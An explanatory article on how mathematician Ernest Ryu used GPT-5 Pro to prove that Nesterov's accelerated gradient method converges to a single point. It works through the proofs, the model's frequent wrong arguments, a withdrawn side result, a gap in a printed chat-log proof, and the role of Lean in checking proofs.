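# Ernest Ryu on what AI systems can and cannot do for research mathematicians

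## Ernest Ryu and the problem he brought to GPT-5

Ernest K. Ryu is an applied mathematician who works on the theory of deep learning and on optimisation theory, the study of algorithms that search for the lowest value of a function. In October 2025 he used GPT-5 Pro, a large language model available through OpenAI's ChatGPT, to prove that Nesterov's accelerated gradient method (NAG), a standard algorithm from 1983, always settles on a single solution. Several specialists, including Ryu, had tried and failed to prove this. It was one of the earliest cases of a language model helping to resolve an open mathematical problem. Ryu has since written and spoken often about what such models do for mathematicians, where they go wrong and what work will remain for people.

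Ryu took his doctorate at Stanford in 2016 and, according to *Ernest K. Ryu*, a copy of his homepage, worked at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) until 2019 and at Seoul National University until 2024, when he returned to UCLA as an assistant professor. That year the INFORMS Optimization Society gave him its prize for young researchers for a 2020 paper on Douglas–Rachford splitting, a method that solves a hard problem by alternating between two easier parts of it. The paper settled a question that had been open for forty years, according to UCLA Department of Mathematics' *Professor Ernest Ryu Awarded 2024 Young Researchers Prize*, so Ryu had already solved one decades-old problem without a language model when he solved another with GPT-5. His publications on dblp's *Ernest K. Ryu*, a bibliography page, also include work on deep learning, such as a 2025 analysis of LoRA, a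 technique for adapting large models with relatively little computation. When he won a Sloan fellowship in 2025, the UCLA Department of Mathematics (2025) described his ambition as "a grand unified theory of acceleration". The October problem was central to his field because NAG is the classic example of acceleration.

It is less clear who employs him now, which matters for how one reads his later opinions. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), published that November, describes him as a UCLA professor. By 2 February 2026, the date of OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026), he had joined OpenAI's synthetic data team to improve the model's mathematics. In April 2026, on OpenAI Podcast's *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, he introduced himself as a researcher who had recently joined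 the company and called the UCLA professorship his previous job. But in August 2026 he gave UCLA as his affiliation and mentioned no OpenAI post in Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, which describes a system for automating work in his field. The UCLA Department of Mathematics' undated directory entry, *Ernest Ryu*, also lists him as an assistant professor. He may hold both positions or be on leave from one of them, but no available source settles it. From February 2026 at the latest, he has assessed OpenAI's models publicly as an employee of the company.

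### The method and the open question

A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. For example, the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,4)$ on the graph of $f(x)=x^2$ has height 2 at $x=1$, where the function is only 1. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point overall.

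Gradient descent is the simplest such algorithm. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the function rises fastest, and moves the opposite way:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{1}{L}\nabla f(x_k).$$

The constant $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change, and mathematicians call a function with such a bound $L$-smooth. For $x^2$, with $L=2$, one step reaches the minimum exactly. Progress is slow when a function is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, because the steep direction limits the step size for both. With $f(u,v)=\tfrac12 u^2+\tfrac1{200}v^2$, $L$ is 1, and $u$ reaches zero in one step while $v$ shrinks by one per cent per step. After a hundred steps, $v$ is still more than a third of its starting value.

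Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method adds momentum. It keeps a second sequence of points, $y_k$, which run a little ahead of $x_k$ in the direction of the last move, and takes the gradient there:

$$x_{k+1} = y_k - \frac{1}{L}\nabla f(y_k), \qquad y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + \beta_k\,(x_{k+1}-x_k),$$

starting from $x_0=y_0$. The number $\beta_k$ sets the strength of the momentum, and a common choice is $k/(k+3)$. That is 0.7 at step 7 and 0.97 at step 97, so an algorithm that has been running for a while carries over almost all of its previous move.

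NAG has a faster guaranteed rate than gradient descent. For gradient descent, the gap between $f(x_k)$ and the minimum value is $O(1/k)$, meaning at most some constant divided by the number of steps $k$. For NAG it is $O(1/k^2)$. Making the guaranteed gap a hundred times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many steps with gradient descent, but only ten times as many with NAG.

Both rates concern the height of the function. Neither says where the points $x_k$ go, and when a function has more than one minimiser the difference is real. Consider a valley with a flat floor from 0 to 1:

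$$f(x)=\begin{cases} x^2 & x<0\\ 0 & 0\le x\le 1\\ (x-1)^2 & x>1.\end{cases}$$

This function is convex and smooth, and every point of the segment is a minimiser. Suppose $x_k$ is $-1/k$ when $k$ is odd and $1+1/k$ when $k$ is even. The function values are exactly $1/k^2$, matching NAG's guarantee, but the points keep alternating between the two ends of the segment. No algorithm produced this sequence, but it shows that the $O(1/k^2)$ theorem alone does not exclude such behaviour. Point convergence, which means that the points $x_k$ approach one particular minimiser and stay near it, is a stronger property that does exclude it.

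Gradient descent has this property, as mathematicians had long known. For NAG, momentum gave a reason for doubt. On the flat floor the gradient is zero, so the algorithm coasts on what remains of its earlier moves, and it may coast out at the far end, where the slope turns it round. Whether this wandering must always die down, for every smooth convex function that has a minimiser, was the open question. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, proved that it must. (On the podcast Ryu, asking aloud whether the method could diverge in the worst case, said that "the answer turned out to be yes". The theorem proves the opposite, so this was evidently a slip.)

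The problem had been open for at least fourteen years, judging by the four earlier works that Jang and Ryu cite when they call it open. The oldest is a 2011 book chapter by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet. Someone may well have asked the question earlier, but the figures in OpenAI's headline (40 years) and from Ryu on the podcast (42) match the age of the method rather than that of any recorded question. Fourteen years is still long enough for many experts to have tried the problem.

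### Ryu's verdicts before October 2025

Ryu began testing ChatGPT in 2023, more on chores than on theorems. One chore was finding a meeting time for people in different time zones. OpenAI reported that the model accounted for the fact that nobody wants to meet between midnight and six in the morning without being told, but that the accuracy of its answers varied widely. Ryu also asked it to turn a description of a baseball season into a precise optimisation problem for a separate program to solve. Such a problem has hard constraints, such as no team playing two games at once, and soft ones, such as rest days after travel, which a schedule may break if necessary. According to OpenAI Academy, the early model sometimes left out constraints, and it failed on schedules of realistic size.

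A third test was splitting the bill after a camping trip on which several people had paid for different things, perhaps 17 items. Ryu recalled on the OpenAI Podcast that models could not do this in 2023, 2024 or early 2025, nor could they schedule a call between Korea, Paris and California. His host, Andrew Mayne, however, recalled that when GPT-4 was released in 2023, he could get time slots for three people but had difficulty with more. All of these accounts are later recollections, shared through OpenAI's own channels without transcripts or scores. They are decent evidence of what Ryu thought at the time, but weaker evidence of exactly what the models could do.

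This changed in 2025 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They reliably solved the scheduling problems that the earlier model had gotten wrong. While writing lectures, Ryu started asking ChatGPT to prove results he knew were true but whose proofs he did not know by heart.

That July, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point in mathematicians' attitudes to that summer. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google DeepMind had scored 35 out of 42 points, in a statement reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal performance. Ryu responded in a thread on X that problem 6, which the models had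 missed, was the one that needed creativity.

There is some support for reading the result that way. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that an Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 exam, on which the models earned gold, had only one by the ratings of the US team's coach, Evan Chen. Still, a single missed problem is weak evidence for a general claim about creativity. On the podcast, Ryu explained his other reservation, that contest problems have fairly short solutions that somebody already knows, which seems to me independent of any one year's exam.

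In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 Pro had proved a result in Ryu's speciality. The problem came from *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, a preprint by Guy Barzilai, Ohad Shamir and Moslem Zamani. It examines whether the function values from gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$ form a convex curve when plotted step by step, meaning that each step reduces the value by no more than the one before. The first version proved that they do for step sizes up to $1/L$ and gave counterexamples above $1.75/L$. Bubeck gave the paper to GPT-5 Pro, which proved the property up to $1.5/L$. By the time he announced this, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani had posted a second version that proved it up to $1.75/L$, closing the gap between the proof and the counterexamples.

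Ryu's thread on the episode divided the proof of a bound into two jobs. Somebody has to choose the base inequalities, the known facts from which the proof will start, and this is the part that more often takes creativity. Then somebody has to combine them, which can be laborious but is mostly calculation. Here specialists already knew which inequality to start from. Jang and Ryu use the same one in their later paper: for any two points $a$ and $b$, every $L$-smooth convex function satisfies

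$$f(a)-f(b)-\langle\nabla f(b),\,a-b\rangle\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(a)-\nabla f(b)\|^2.$$

The combining can be short. Write $g_0$ and $g_1$ for the gradients at two successive points $x_0$ and $x_1$, and let $x_2$ be the point after them. Using the inequality once to compare $x_0$ with $x_1$ and once to compare $x_2$ with $x_1$ gives

$$\big(f(x_0)-f(x_1)\big)-\big(f(x_1)-f(x_2)\big)\ \ge\ \eta\langle g_1,\,g_0-g_1\rangle+\frac{1}{2L}\|g_0-g_1\|^2.$$

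Applying the inequality to $x_0$ and $x_1$ in both directions and adding the results gives $\eta\langle g_0,\,g_0-g_1\rangle\ge\frac1L\|g_0-g_1\|^2$. The first term on the right above is therefore at least $(\frac1L-\eta)\|g_0-g_1\|^2$, and the whole right-hand side is at least $(\frac{3}{2L}-\eta)\|g_0-g_1\|^2$. This is nonnegative when $\eta\le 1.5/L$, the bound GPT-5 Pro reached. Reaching $1.75/L$ requires combining instances of the same inequality more cleverly.

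Ryu was impressed, but he estimated that an experienced PhD student could work out the proof in a few hours, and concluded that GPT-5 did not exceed human experts. His conclusion holds up well for that proof, since human experts had obtained the stronger bound, but it was a good guide to AI's abilities for only about a year. By 21 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an internal model whose training had begun only on 28 August had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems.

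In the autumn of 2025 people were still arguing online about whether ChatGPT could do research mathematics, and Ryu decided to test it himself. He wanted a problem that had been open long enough for others to have attempted it, but that might still have a short proof. He chose the point convergence of NAG, on which he had already spent more than 40 hours without AI and without making progress. By his own standard from August, it was also a harder test than the step-size problem, where everyone in the field knew which inequality to start with. For NAG, the established techniques worked only on versions of the method with stronger damping, and nobody knew what to use instead.

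## What the model contributed: proposing and testing proof ideas

Ryu worked on the problem for three consecutive evenings. He started after his son went to bed at eight and tried to stop by midnight, so he had about twelve hours in all. He began by asking GPT-5 Pro about the Nesterov ODE, the continuous-time counterpart of NAG. The solution to this differential equation is a smooth curve $X(t)$, whereas NAG produces a sequence of separate points.

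The first proof Ryu got back contained a calculation mistake, which he corrected, according to OpenAI Academy. He added steps he had found to be correct to a growing prompt, dropped exhausted lines of argument, and pushed the model towards approaches it had not tried. By OpenAI's count, he went through nearly a dozen approaches. Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80 per cent of the arguments were wrong, but a wrong argument sometimes contained an idea that was new to Ryu, which he would extract and ask the model to develop. He compared the work to running through a maze, opening doors onto empty rooms and remembering the dead ends. On the third night, the model made a small step that "looked different" from the earlier attempts, and a proof followed. Ryu announced it on X on 21 October 2025.

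Nobody knows how much time this saved, because Ryu never found the proof unaided. He thought the model had made him three to ten times faster. On the OpenAI Podcast he said that without it he might have needed another month, on top of the 40 hours he had already spent without success. These estimates are roughly consistent, since twelve hours at that rate would replace 36 to 120 hours of unaided work, and a month of four-hour evenings is about 120 hours. Quanta Magazine reported similar impressions from other mathematicians, who were doing in a day what had once taken weeks or months.

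Ryu told OpenAI that weeks of working alone on the problem were "never going to happen", because after three days of trying hard he would have given up and moved to another problem. With the model he felt he was making progress, and he kept going. If he is right, the main effect of the speed was to keep him working on a problem he would otherwise have dropped.

### The proof in continuous time

Weijie Su, Stephen Boyd and Emmanuel Candès introduced the Nesterov ODE in 2014. In its general form it is

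$$\ddot X+\frac{r}{t}\,\dot X+\nabla f(X)=0,$$

where the curve starts from rest at some point $X_0$. One can picture a ball rolling downhill against friction that weakens as time passes. The parameter $r$ sets the strength of the friction, and NAG corresponds to $r=3$. The 3 comes from the momentum factor $k/(k+3)$, which falls short of 1 by about $3/k$, so the algorithm loses roughly that fraction of its speed at step $k$.

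On the flat valley floor of the earlier example, only friction acts on the ball. With $r=3$, a ball that enters the floor at time $t_1$ with speed $v$ can coast at most $vt_1/2$ further. Specialists knew that $vt_1$ stays below some constant, but that alone does not stop the ball from crossing back and forth forever. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) reports that earlier work had ruled this out for functions of one variable, like this valley, but only under restrictive assumptions for functions of several variables.

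The proof follows an energy function. For any minimiser $z$, with $f_\star$ for the minimum value, let

$$\mathcal E_z(t)=t^2\big(f(X)-f_\star\big)+\tfrac12\big\|t\dot X+2(X-z)\big\|^2 .$$

The vector inside the norm has derivative $t\ddot X+3\dot X$, which by the ODE equals $-t\nabla f(X)$. When one differentiates the whole expression, the terms containing both $\dot X$ and the gradient cancel, and what remains is

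$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathcal E_z=2t\big(f(X)-f_\star-\langle\nabla f(X),X-z\rangle\big)\le 0 .$$

A convex function lies above its tangents, so the tangent at $X$ has height at most $f_\star$ at $z$, and the bracket cannot be positive. The energy therefore never increases, and since it cannot fall below zero, it converges. The energy also bounds the vector inside the norm. Since $X-z$ is half a weighted average of that vector's past values, the trajectory is bounded too.

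All of this was in the literature before October 2025. The new part concerns cluster points, the points to which a trajectory returns arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. A bounded trajectory has at least one. Every cluster point is a minimiser here, because $f(X)$ approaches $f_\star$, and if there is only one the trajectory converges to it. So suppose there are two, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the squared distances from $X$ to each. Expanding the square in the energy gives

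$$\mathcal E_{z}=t^2\big(f(X)-f_\star\big)+\tfrac12t^2\|\dot X\|^2+t\,h_z'+2h_z .$$

Only the last two terms depend on $z$. Subtracting the energy for $z_2$ from the energy for $z_1$ therefore removes the height and the speed, the two quantities that are hard to control, and leaves

$$t(h_1-h_2)'+2(h_1-h_2)=H(t),$$

where $H$ is the difference of the two energies. Both energies have limits, so $H$ has one too. Multiplying by $t$ turns the left side into the derivative of $t^2(h_1-h_2)$, and integrating gives

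$$h_1-h_2=\frac1{t^2}\int_0^t sH(s)\,ds .$$

The right side is half a weighted average of the past values of $H$, with more weight on later times. As $H$ converges, the average converges to the same limit, so $h_1-h_2$ approaches half that limit.

Because $h_1-h_2$ has a single limit, the trajectory can't keep returning close to two different points $z_1$ and $z_2$. Near $z_1$, $h_1-h_2$ is close to $-\|z_1-z_2\|^2$, and near $z_2$ it is close to $+\|z_1-z_2\|^2$, so a single limit requires $z_1=z_2$. In the valley, take $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$, the two ends of the floor. Then $h_1-h_2=x^2-(x-1)^2=2x-1$. If a ball kept returning to both ends forever, $2x-1$ would keep returning to $-1$ and $+1$, which is impossible because the proof shows that it has only one limit.

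### Why earlier methods stalled at $r=3$

Researchers had already proved convergence for $r>3$, using almost the same energy with $r-1$ in place of the 2. With the stronger friction, that energy falls at a rate of at least $(r-3)\,t\,(f(X)-f_\star)$. It can't fall by more than its starting value, so

$$\int_0^\infty t\,\big(f(X)-f_\star\big)\,dt\ \le\ \frac{\mathcal E_z(0)}{r-3}.$$

From this bound and a similar one on $\int t\|\dot X\|^2dt$ they could show that the distance from the trajectory to every minimiser has a limit, which implies convergence. But the bound is ten times the starting energy at $r=3.1$ and a hundred times at $r=3.01$, and there is no bound at $r=3$. The new proof needs only a weaker condition, that the difference between two squared distances has a limit.

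In October 2025, Boţ and colleagues doubted that such bounds hold at $r=3$. The following April, *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer* (Ryu, 2026) gave an example in which the trajectory converges although both integrals are infinite. Ryu concluded that earlier attempts of this kind had been on an "unviable path". This is right for the continuous-time theorem, which covers every differentiable convex function. But the gradient in his example changes too abruptly near the minimum for the function to be $L$-smooth, so the example does not rule out the earlier approach for the $L$-smooth functions on which NAG runs.

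### From the curve back to the algorithm

Optimisation researchers wanted a theorem about NAG, but the continuous-time proof was about a curve. Jang and Ryu therefore gave ChatGPT the source text of that proof and a statement of the theorem for NAG, and asked for a proof that used the same ideas. OpenAI Academy reports that a single prompt was enough.

The discrete proof has the same shape. With the momentum factor $k/(k+3)$, let $t_k=(k+2)/2$ and define an auxiliary point by stretching the latest step $t_k$ times:

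$$v_{k+1}=x_k+t_k(x_{k+1}-x_k).$$

The quantity $t_{k-1}^2(f(x_k)-f_\star)+\frac L2\|v_k-z\|^2$ never increases. Writing it down for two cluster points and subtracting removes the function values again, and what is left implies that $\langle v_k,z_1-z_2\rangle$ has a limit. Rearranging the definition of $v_{k+1}$ gives

$$x_{k+1}=\Big(1-\frac1{t_k}\Big)x_k+\frac1{t_k}\,v_{k+1},$$

so each new point is an average of the old point and the auxiliary one. The limit carries over from $v_k$ to $x_k$ because the weights $1/t_k$ add up to infinity, as the harmonic series does. This condition matters. Bauschke and Moursi (2026), in *Understanding FISTA's weak convergence*, give an example with faster-shrinking weights in which every value fed into the average is 0, yet the average starts at 1 and never gets below about 0.27. For NAG the limit does carry over, and the two cluster points coincide as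 before.

Ryu announced the discrete result on 24 October. The same day, Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen sent him and Jang a manuscript that also proved it. They had started from his 21 October post, whose proof they called "surprisingly simple", and had worked independently of his 24 October announcement. Their theorem also covers infinite-dimensional spaces and FISTA, a popular relative of NAG for functions that are partly non-smooth. They considered Ryu's first discrete proof "unnecessarily convoluted" and had privately pointed him and Jang to the lemma about averages that shortened it.

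One group had read the other's post, so the two did not find the key idea independently. The episode does suggest that specialists could easily do the rest once the continuous-time argument was public. Jang and Ryu believe that, with that argument in hand, they could have done the discrete case themselves in a day or two.

### How much of the proof was the model's

OpenAI and Ryu have described the decisive step differently. According to OpenAI's article of November 2025, the model proposed a way of restructuring the equations that was wrong as written. Ryu noticed a useful feature in it, made it rigorous on his own, tested it with targeted questions and wrote out the final proof. The article credits GPT-5 with several key steps but says it could not assemble them into a complete proof on its own. Jang and Ryu, however, write that ChatGPT did "ultimately produce the final proof argument".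 They credit themselves with throwing out wrong arguments, collecting the facts that held up, choosing which lines to pursue and deciding when an approach was exhausted.

Oddly, the company gives its model less credit than the mathematicians do. Part of the difference is wording, since a model that needs a person to discard four in five of its arguments has not assembled a proof alone, even if it produced the remaining one. But the two accounts really do disagree about who did the final stretch of reasoning. The paper deserves more weight here because the two people who did the work signed it. Neither source identifies the third night's suggestion as the subtraction of the two energies, though Jang and Ryu call that subtraction the crucial step and write that Ryu and several other researchers had missed it.

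After the announcement, James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt that had led GPT-5 Pro to produce a proof of the continuous-time theorem without further steering. The prompt states the equation, asks for a proof of convergence, forbids web search, and ends by suggesting that the model consider pairs of possible cluster points and analyse what happens to them. When Jang and Ryu tried it in October 2025, they got what they judged a correct proof on the third attempt, but the proof in the log they printed relies on one of the integrals that Ryu's 2026 example shows can be infinite.

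The prompt's closing suggestion, which they call "quite mild", gives more help than that, because the whole proof is built on comparing two cluster points. The prompt also tells the model that the theorem is true, which nobody knew when Ryu began on the first evening. Still, the model had to find the quantity to compare, which the experts had missed. The test can no longer be repeated cleanly, because OpenAI has withdrawn the original GPT-5 Pro, and its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, finds the published proof online. With web search forbidden, GPT-5.2 Pro solves the problem again, but outsiders cannot tell whether the solution was in its training data.

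Jang and Ryu also report that GPT-5 and later versions failed to prove point convergence of NAG directly in discrete time. Jang and Ryu attribute much of their success to working through the differential equation first, and it was Ryu, rather than the model, who started there.

Jang and Ryu call the result "quite simple in hindsight" and say people could have found it without AI. Bauschke and Moursi, who took no part in the work, call it a "remarkable result" and a milestone of 2025, but they also wrote a version of the discrete proof for undergraduates and list its main ingredients as facts available in September 2025. Both judgements can be right. In August, Ryu had distinguished choosing the starting facts from the labour of combining them. In those terms, the starting facts were already available, and the creative part was seeing that one copy of a familiar energy should be subtracted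 from another. Saverio Salzo soon extended the proof to inexact computations and randomly sampled gradients, and *Trajectory convergence and $o(t^{-2})$ rates for Nesterov accelerated primal-dual dynamics* (2026) uses the same contradiction between two cluster points for problems with constraints.

By April 2026 the division of labour had changed. Ryu attributes every proof in his paper on infinite path length to an internal OpenAI model and describes his own role as digesting the proofs and editing the text for clarity. The main theorem, which is harder to guess than the one from October, is that a trajectory of the Nesterov ODE can travel an infinite distance while converging to a minimiser. The example is a bowl-shaped function on the plane, round near the bottom, with a slope added on one side that sets the trajectory circling. In the round part, friction reduces the angular momentum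 in proportion to $1/t^3$, so it equals $\kappa/t^3$ for some constant $\kappa$. At distance $\rho$ from the minimum, the sideways speed is then $\kappa/(t^3\rho)$. Since $\rho$ is at most a constant times $(\log t)/t^2$, that speed is at least a constant times $1/(t\log t)$, whose integral is infinite. The same example gives the infinite integrals that ruled out the old approach to proving convergence. OpenAI's remark that the model could not assemble a proof alone was therefore out of date for its internal models within five months.

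### Results from unfamiliar fields

Ryu also credits the models with breadth. In OpenAI's article he recalled that GPT-5 "would propose something completely out of the blue". OpenAI added that it invented no new tools, but was good at using existing ones and at finding ideas in papers slightly outside his area. On the podcast in April 2026, Ryu said that much research mathematics is so specialised that an author may expect five living people to read a paper. A result that would solve his problem could be in a field he has never studied, unknown to him for decades. A model that has read the result can point him to it. He would still have to learn enough of that field to use it, but he could not have found it by himself.

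His own theorem is weak evidence for this. The finished proof consists of an energy function from his own subfield, a linear differential equation and a limit. Anything the model borrowed from outside that subfield may have helped him rule things out, but none of it appears in the proof.

On the same podcast, Sébastien Bubeck described how GPT-5 found a paper from an unrelated field that answered a question posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left hundreds of open problems. The paper did not mention Erdős and used different language, so connecting it to his question took some mathematics. A colleague then searched systematically and found ten more such answers. All of them already existed, as Bubeck acknowledged after many readers took his announcement to mean that GPT-5 had produced new proofs.

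Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a stronger case, in which the proof itself was new. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. The model used a formula that was well known in related areas but nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. This is very close to what Ryu describes, except that the person typing the prompt was not a specialist. The raw proof was poor, so specialists afterwards had to work out how it was meant to work.

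Ryu said in April 2026 that ChatGPT could do all the mathematics a physicist or chemist needs, including differential geometry, provided they check the results and run simulations. He gave no figures to support this. The checking matters because a chemist who borrows a theorem from differential geometry is less able to spot a faulty step than Ryu was with an energy function he had known for years.

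## Where the model errs, and how its proofs are checked

Jang and Ryu estimated that about 80 per cent of the model's arguments were wrong. Their estimate describes GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, mostly at work on the continuous-time problem. They published no count, and bad guesses are more likely on an open problem, so the figure is not an error rate for mathematics in general. According to OpenAI, many arguments seemed plausible until Ryu inspected them and found that they failed. He said he had to be "vigilant in checking the calculation steps", though this was still much faster than calculating by hand.

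Ryu checked the model's results in two stages. He first asked the model to review a result in a new chat, which worked better than asking in the conversation that had produced it. According to OpenAI, this was because a new chat kept errors from accumulating. He then went through all the details himself.

When most of the arguments under review are wrong, even a good reviewer can accept many wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh chat rejects 80 per cent of wrong arguments and accepts 90 per cent of correct ones. Of 100 arguments, 20 of them correct, it would accept 18 correct ones and 16 wrong ones, so almost half of those accepted would be wrong. The second stage has to separate the correct from the wrong, which Ryu could do because he knew the subject. According to OpenAI, he thinks anyone using AI must be fluent enough in a field to notice when the model is making mistakes.

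### The withdrawn result

Ryu's checking failed at least once, in the same paper. Jang and Ryu released the first version quickly because their posts on X had attracted so much attention. Besides the main theorem, that version covered the Nesterov ODE with friction weaker than $r=3$. On a flat valley floor, a ball that enters at time $t_1$ with speed $v$ has slowed to $v(t_1/t)^r$ by time $t$. If $r$ is 1 or less, the ball can coast any distance, and Jang and Ryu gave an example in which it rolls from side to side forever. If $r$ is greater than 1, it can coast at most $vt_1/(r-1)$. For $r$ between 1 and 3, they claimed that the trajectory converges whenever the set of minimisers is bounded.

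They withdrew that claim in the second version because of an error in the proof. They attributed the error to checking a side result less closely than the main theorem.

The printed proof fails at its last step. For $r<3$ the energy function carries an extra factor $t^{r-3}$, which shrinks to zero. Subtracting the energies for two cluster points, as in the proof for $r=3$, gives

$$t\,D'+(r-1)\,D=\frac{2\,t^{3-r}}{r-1}\,H(t),$$

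where $D$ is $h_1-h_2$, the difference between the squared distances to the two points, and $H$ has a limit. Jang and Ryu showed correctly that this limit must be zero, since otherwise $D$ would grow like $t^{3-r}$, which is impossible for a bounded trajectory. They then concluded that $D$ itself tends to zero. But all that follows is that $D$ grows more slowly than $t^{3-r}$, and every bounded quantity does that.

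For example, take $r=2$ and $D=\sin(\log t)$. The equation holds with

$$H(t)=\frac{\sin(\log t)+\cos(\log t)}{2t},$$

which tends to zero, while $D$ swings between $-1$ and $1$ forever. This doesn't disprove the claimed theorem, because no actual trajectory need behave like that, but it does show that the proof is invalid. At $r=3$ the factor $t^{3-r}$ is 1, and the same function would need an $H$ that never settles, so the main theorem is unaffected.

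In the first version, Jang and Ryu called the extension to weaker friction "relatively straightforward". They had obtained it from ChatGPT with the same kind of prompt that had produced the correct proof for NAG. The flawed argument therefore looked like a routine adaptation of a sound one, which probably made the error harder to catch. They were more careful when ChatGPT could not prove that trajectories stay bounded for $r<3$ in general, re-examining the question themselves to make sure they had not missed a simple argument before listing it as open.

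The second version describes the whole range between 1 and 3 as open. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample for it.

### A gap in a printed proof

The second version also includes the chat log from James R. Lee's single prompt. Jang and Ryu judged the log's proof of the $r=3$ theorem correct, but a close reading of the printed text shows a gap.

In the notation used for the continuous-time proof, the log's energy function for a minimiser $a$ amounts to

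$$F_a(t)=t^2\big(f(X)-f_\star\big)+\tfrac12t^2\|\dot X\|^2+\tfrac12t\,h_a'+h_a-\int_0^t s\big(f(X(s))-f_\star\big)\,ds .$$

Differentiating this and using the ODE and convexity gives $F_a'\le -t\|\dot X\|^2$, so $F_a$ never increases. According to the log, $F_a$ is also bounded below. If so, it has a limit and the integral of $t\|\dot X\|^2$ is finite. But the terms before the integral are all bounded, so $F_a$ is bounded below only if the integral is finite, and the log contains no proof that it is.

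The missing step is false in general, so it can't be supplied. In Ryu's infinite-path example, both integrals are infinite and $F_a$ falls without limit, even though the function is convex and differentiable, the only properties assumed in the log. The log also contains a smaller error. Where $t\|\dot X\|\ge\varepsilon$, it gives the bound $t\|\dot X\|^2\ge\varepsilon^2$, but only $t\|\dot X\|^2\ge\varepsilon^2/t$ follows, so at $t=100$ the bound is a hundred times too large.

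The proof in the body of the paper has neither problem, because its energy can't fall below zero. The two proofs are very close, since $F_a-F_b$ is half the difference of the paper's energies for $a$ and $b$. One can repair the log by halving its first two terms and dropping the integral, which leaves half the paper's energy. GPT-5 Pro had the right idea and reached a true conclusion, but one of its steps was false, and two experts on the theorem seem to have missed it. They may have been less suspicious because they already knew the conclusion was true.

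### What Lean checks

A proof assistant such as Lean would have rejected that step. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which an author writes out every definition, statement and step, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Mathematicians ordinarily leave out whatever they think the reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to include it. The model would therefore have had to prove that the integral is finite, and it could not have done so.

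By August 2026 Ryu was using Lean in his own research. Kim and colleagues, whose system AutoOPT automates work in optimisation, count a theorem as formally verified only after three checks. Lean checks the proof. A separate program, the comparator, then confirms which statement the proof establishes and which assumptions it uses. The human authors then confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in their paper.

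They include the last check because a formal theorem may be weaker than the claim in prose. With NAG, someone could define "convergence" in Lean as the function values approaching the minimum. Lean would correctly accept a proof, but the theorem would be the one known since 1983 and would not settle whether the points converge. They also warn about placeholders. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue, so a long file may look finished when it lacks a central step.

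Kim and colleagues also want authors to label every claim as human-verified, formally verified, LLM-verified, numerical evidence or conjecture. This would help readers, who often can't tell whether anyone has checked an AI-generated argument. But the labels record the kind of check, not how thorough it was. Authors could in good faith have labelled both the withdrawn theorem and the printed log "human-verified". Kim and colleagues do add that authors must exercise due diligence and are "ultimately accountable for the work they publish".

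Lean itself has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let the security company produce a nonsensical but apparently checked proof of the theorem. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the piece was empty using the definition and that it was not empty using the compiled code, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

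Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. It was not in the kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The bogus proof was also detectable because it relied on the compiler being correct, and this assumption appeared as an extra item when Trail of Bits listed the proof's axioms in Lean. Kim and colleagues used Lean 4.32.0, one of the affected versions, but their comparator is designed to catch this kind of extra assumption.

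### Models as referees

On the OpenAI Podcast of 28 April 2026, Ryu said that current models were "not perfect at verifying mathematics", but very good at it and much more patient than people. He said that checking a reputable author's plausible 300-page proof of an important result can take years, because several people have to read it, examine the details and try to extend it. Sometimes a field accepts a proof and later discovers that it is beyond repair. He expected that with AI, mathematicians would get a verdict on a week-old paper instead of waiting five years.

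He added that many published mathematics papers contain minor mistakes and "a lot of them do have major mistakes". Ryu, by then an OpenAI employee, said the company knew this from testing papers with its models, but he gave no figures. Mathematicians who publish wrong proofs lose reputation, and he thought the field needed more of that accountability. He wanted whoever controls an agent, not the model, to be responsible for its output. Bubeck, his fellow guest, suggested that models should flag doubtful passages for human referees but not decide whether to accept a paper.

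At the time, the evidence for using models as referees was mixed. Castelvecchi (2026), in a *Nature* feature that May titled *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported that language models still missed many errors and found some that did not exist. Checking proofs in Lean was safer, but authors could express only a limited range of mathematics in it. In February, specialists had given AI systems their own unpublished problems in a trial called First Proof. Only one of the submitted solutions was verified in Lean, and in May it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct.

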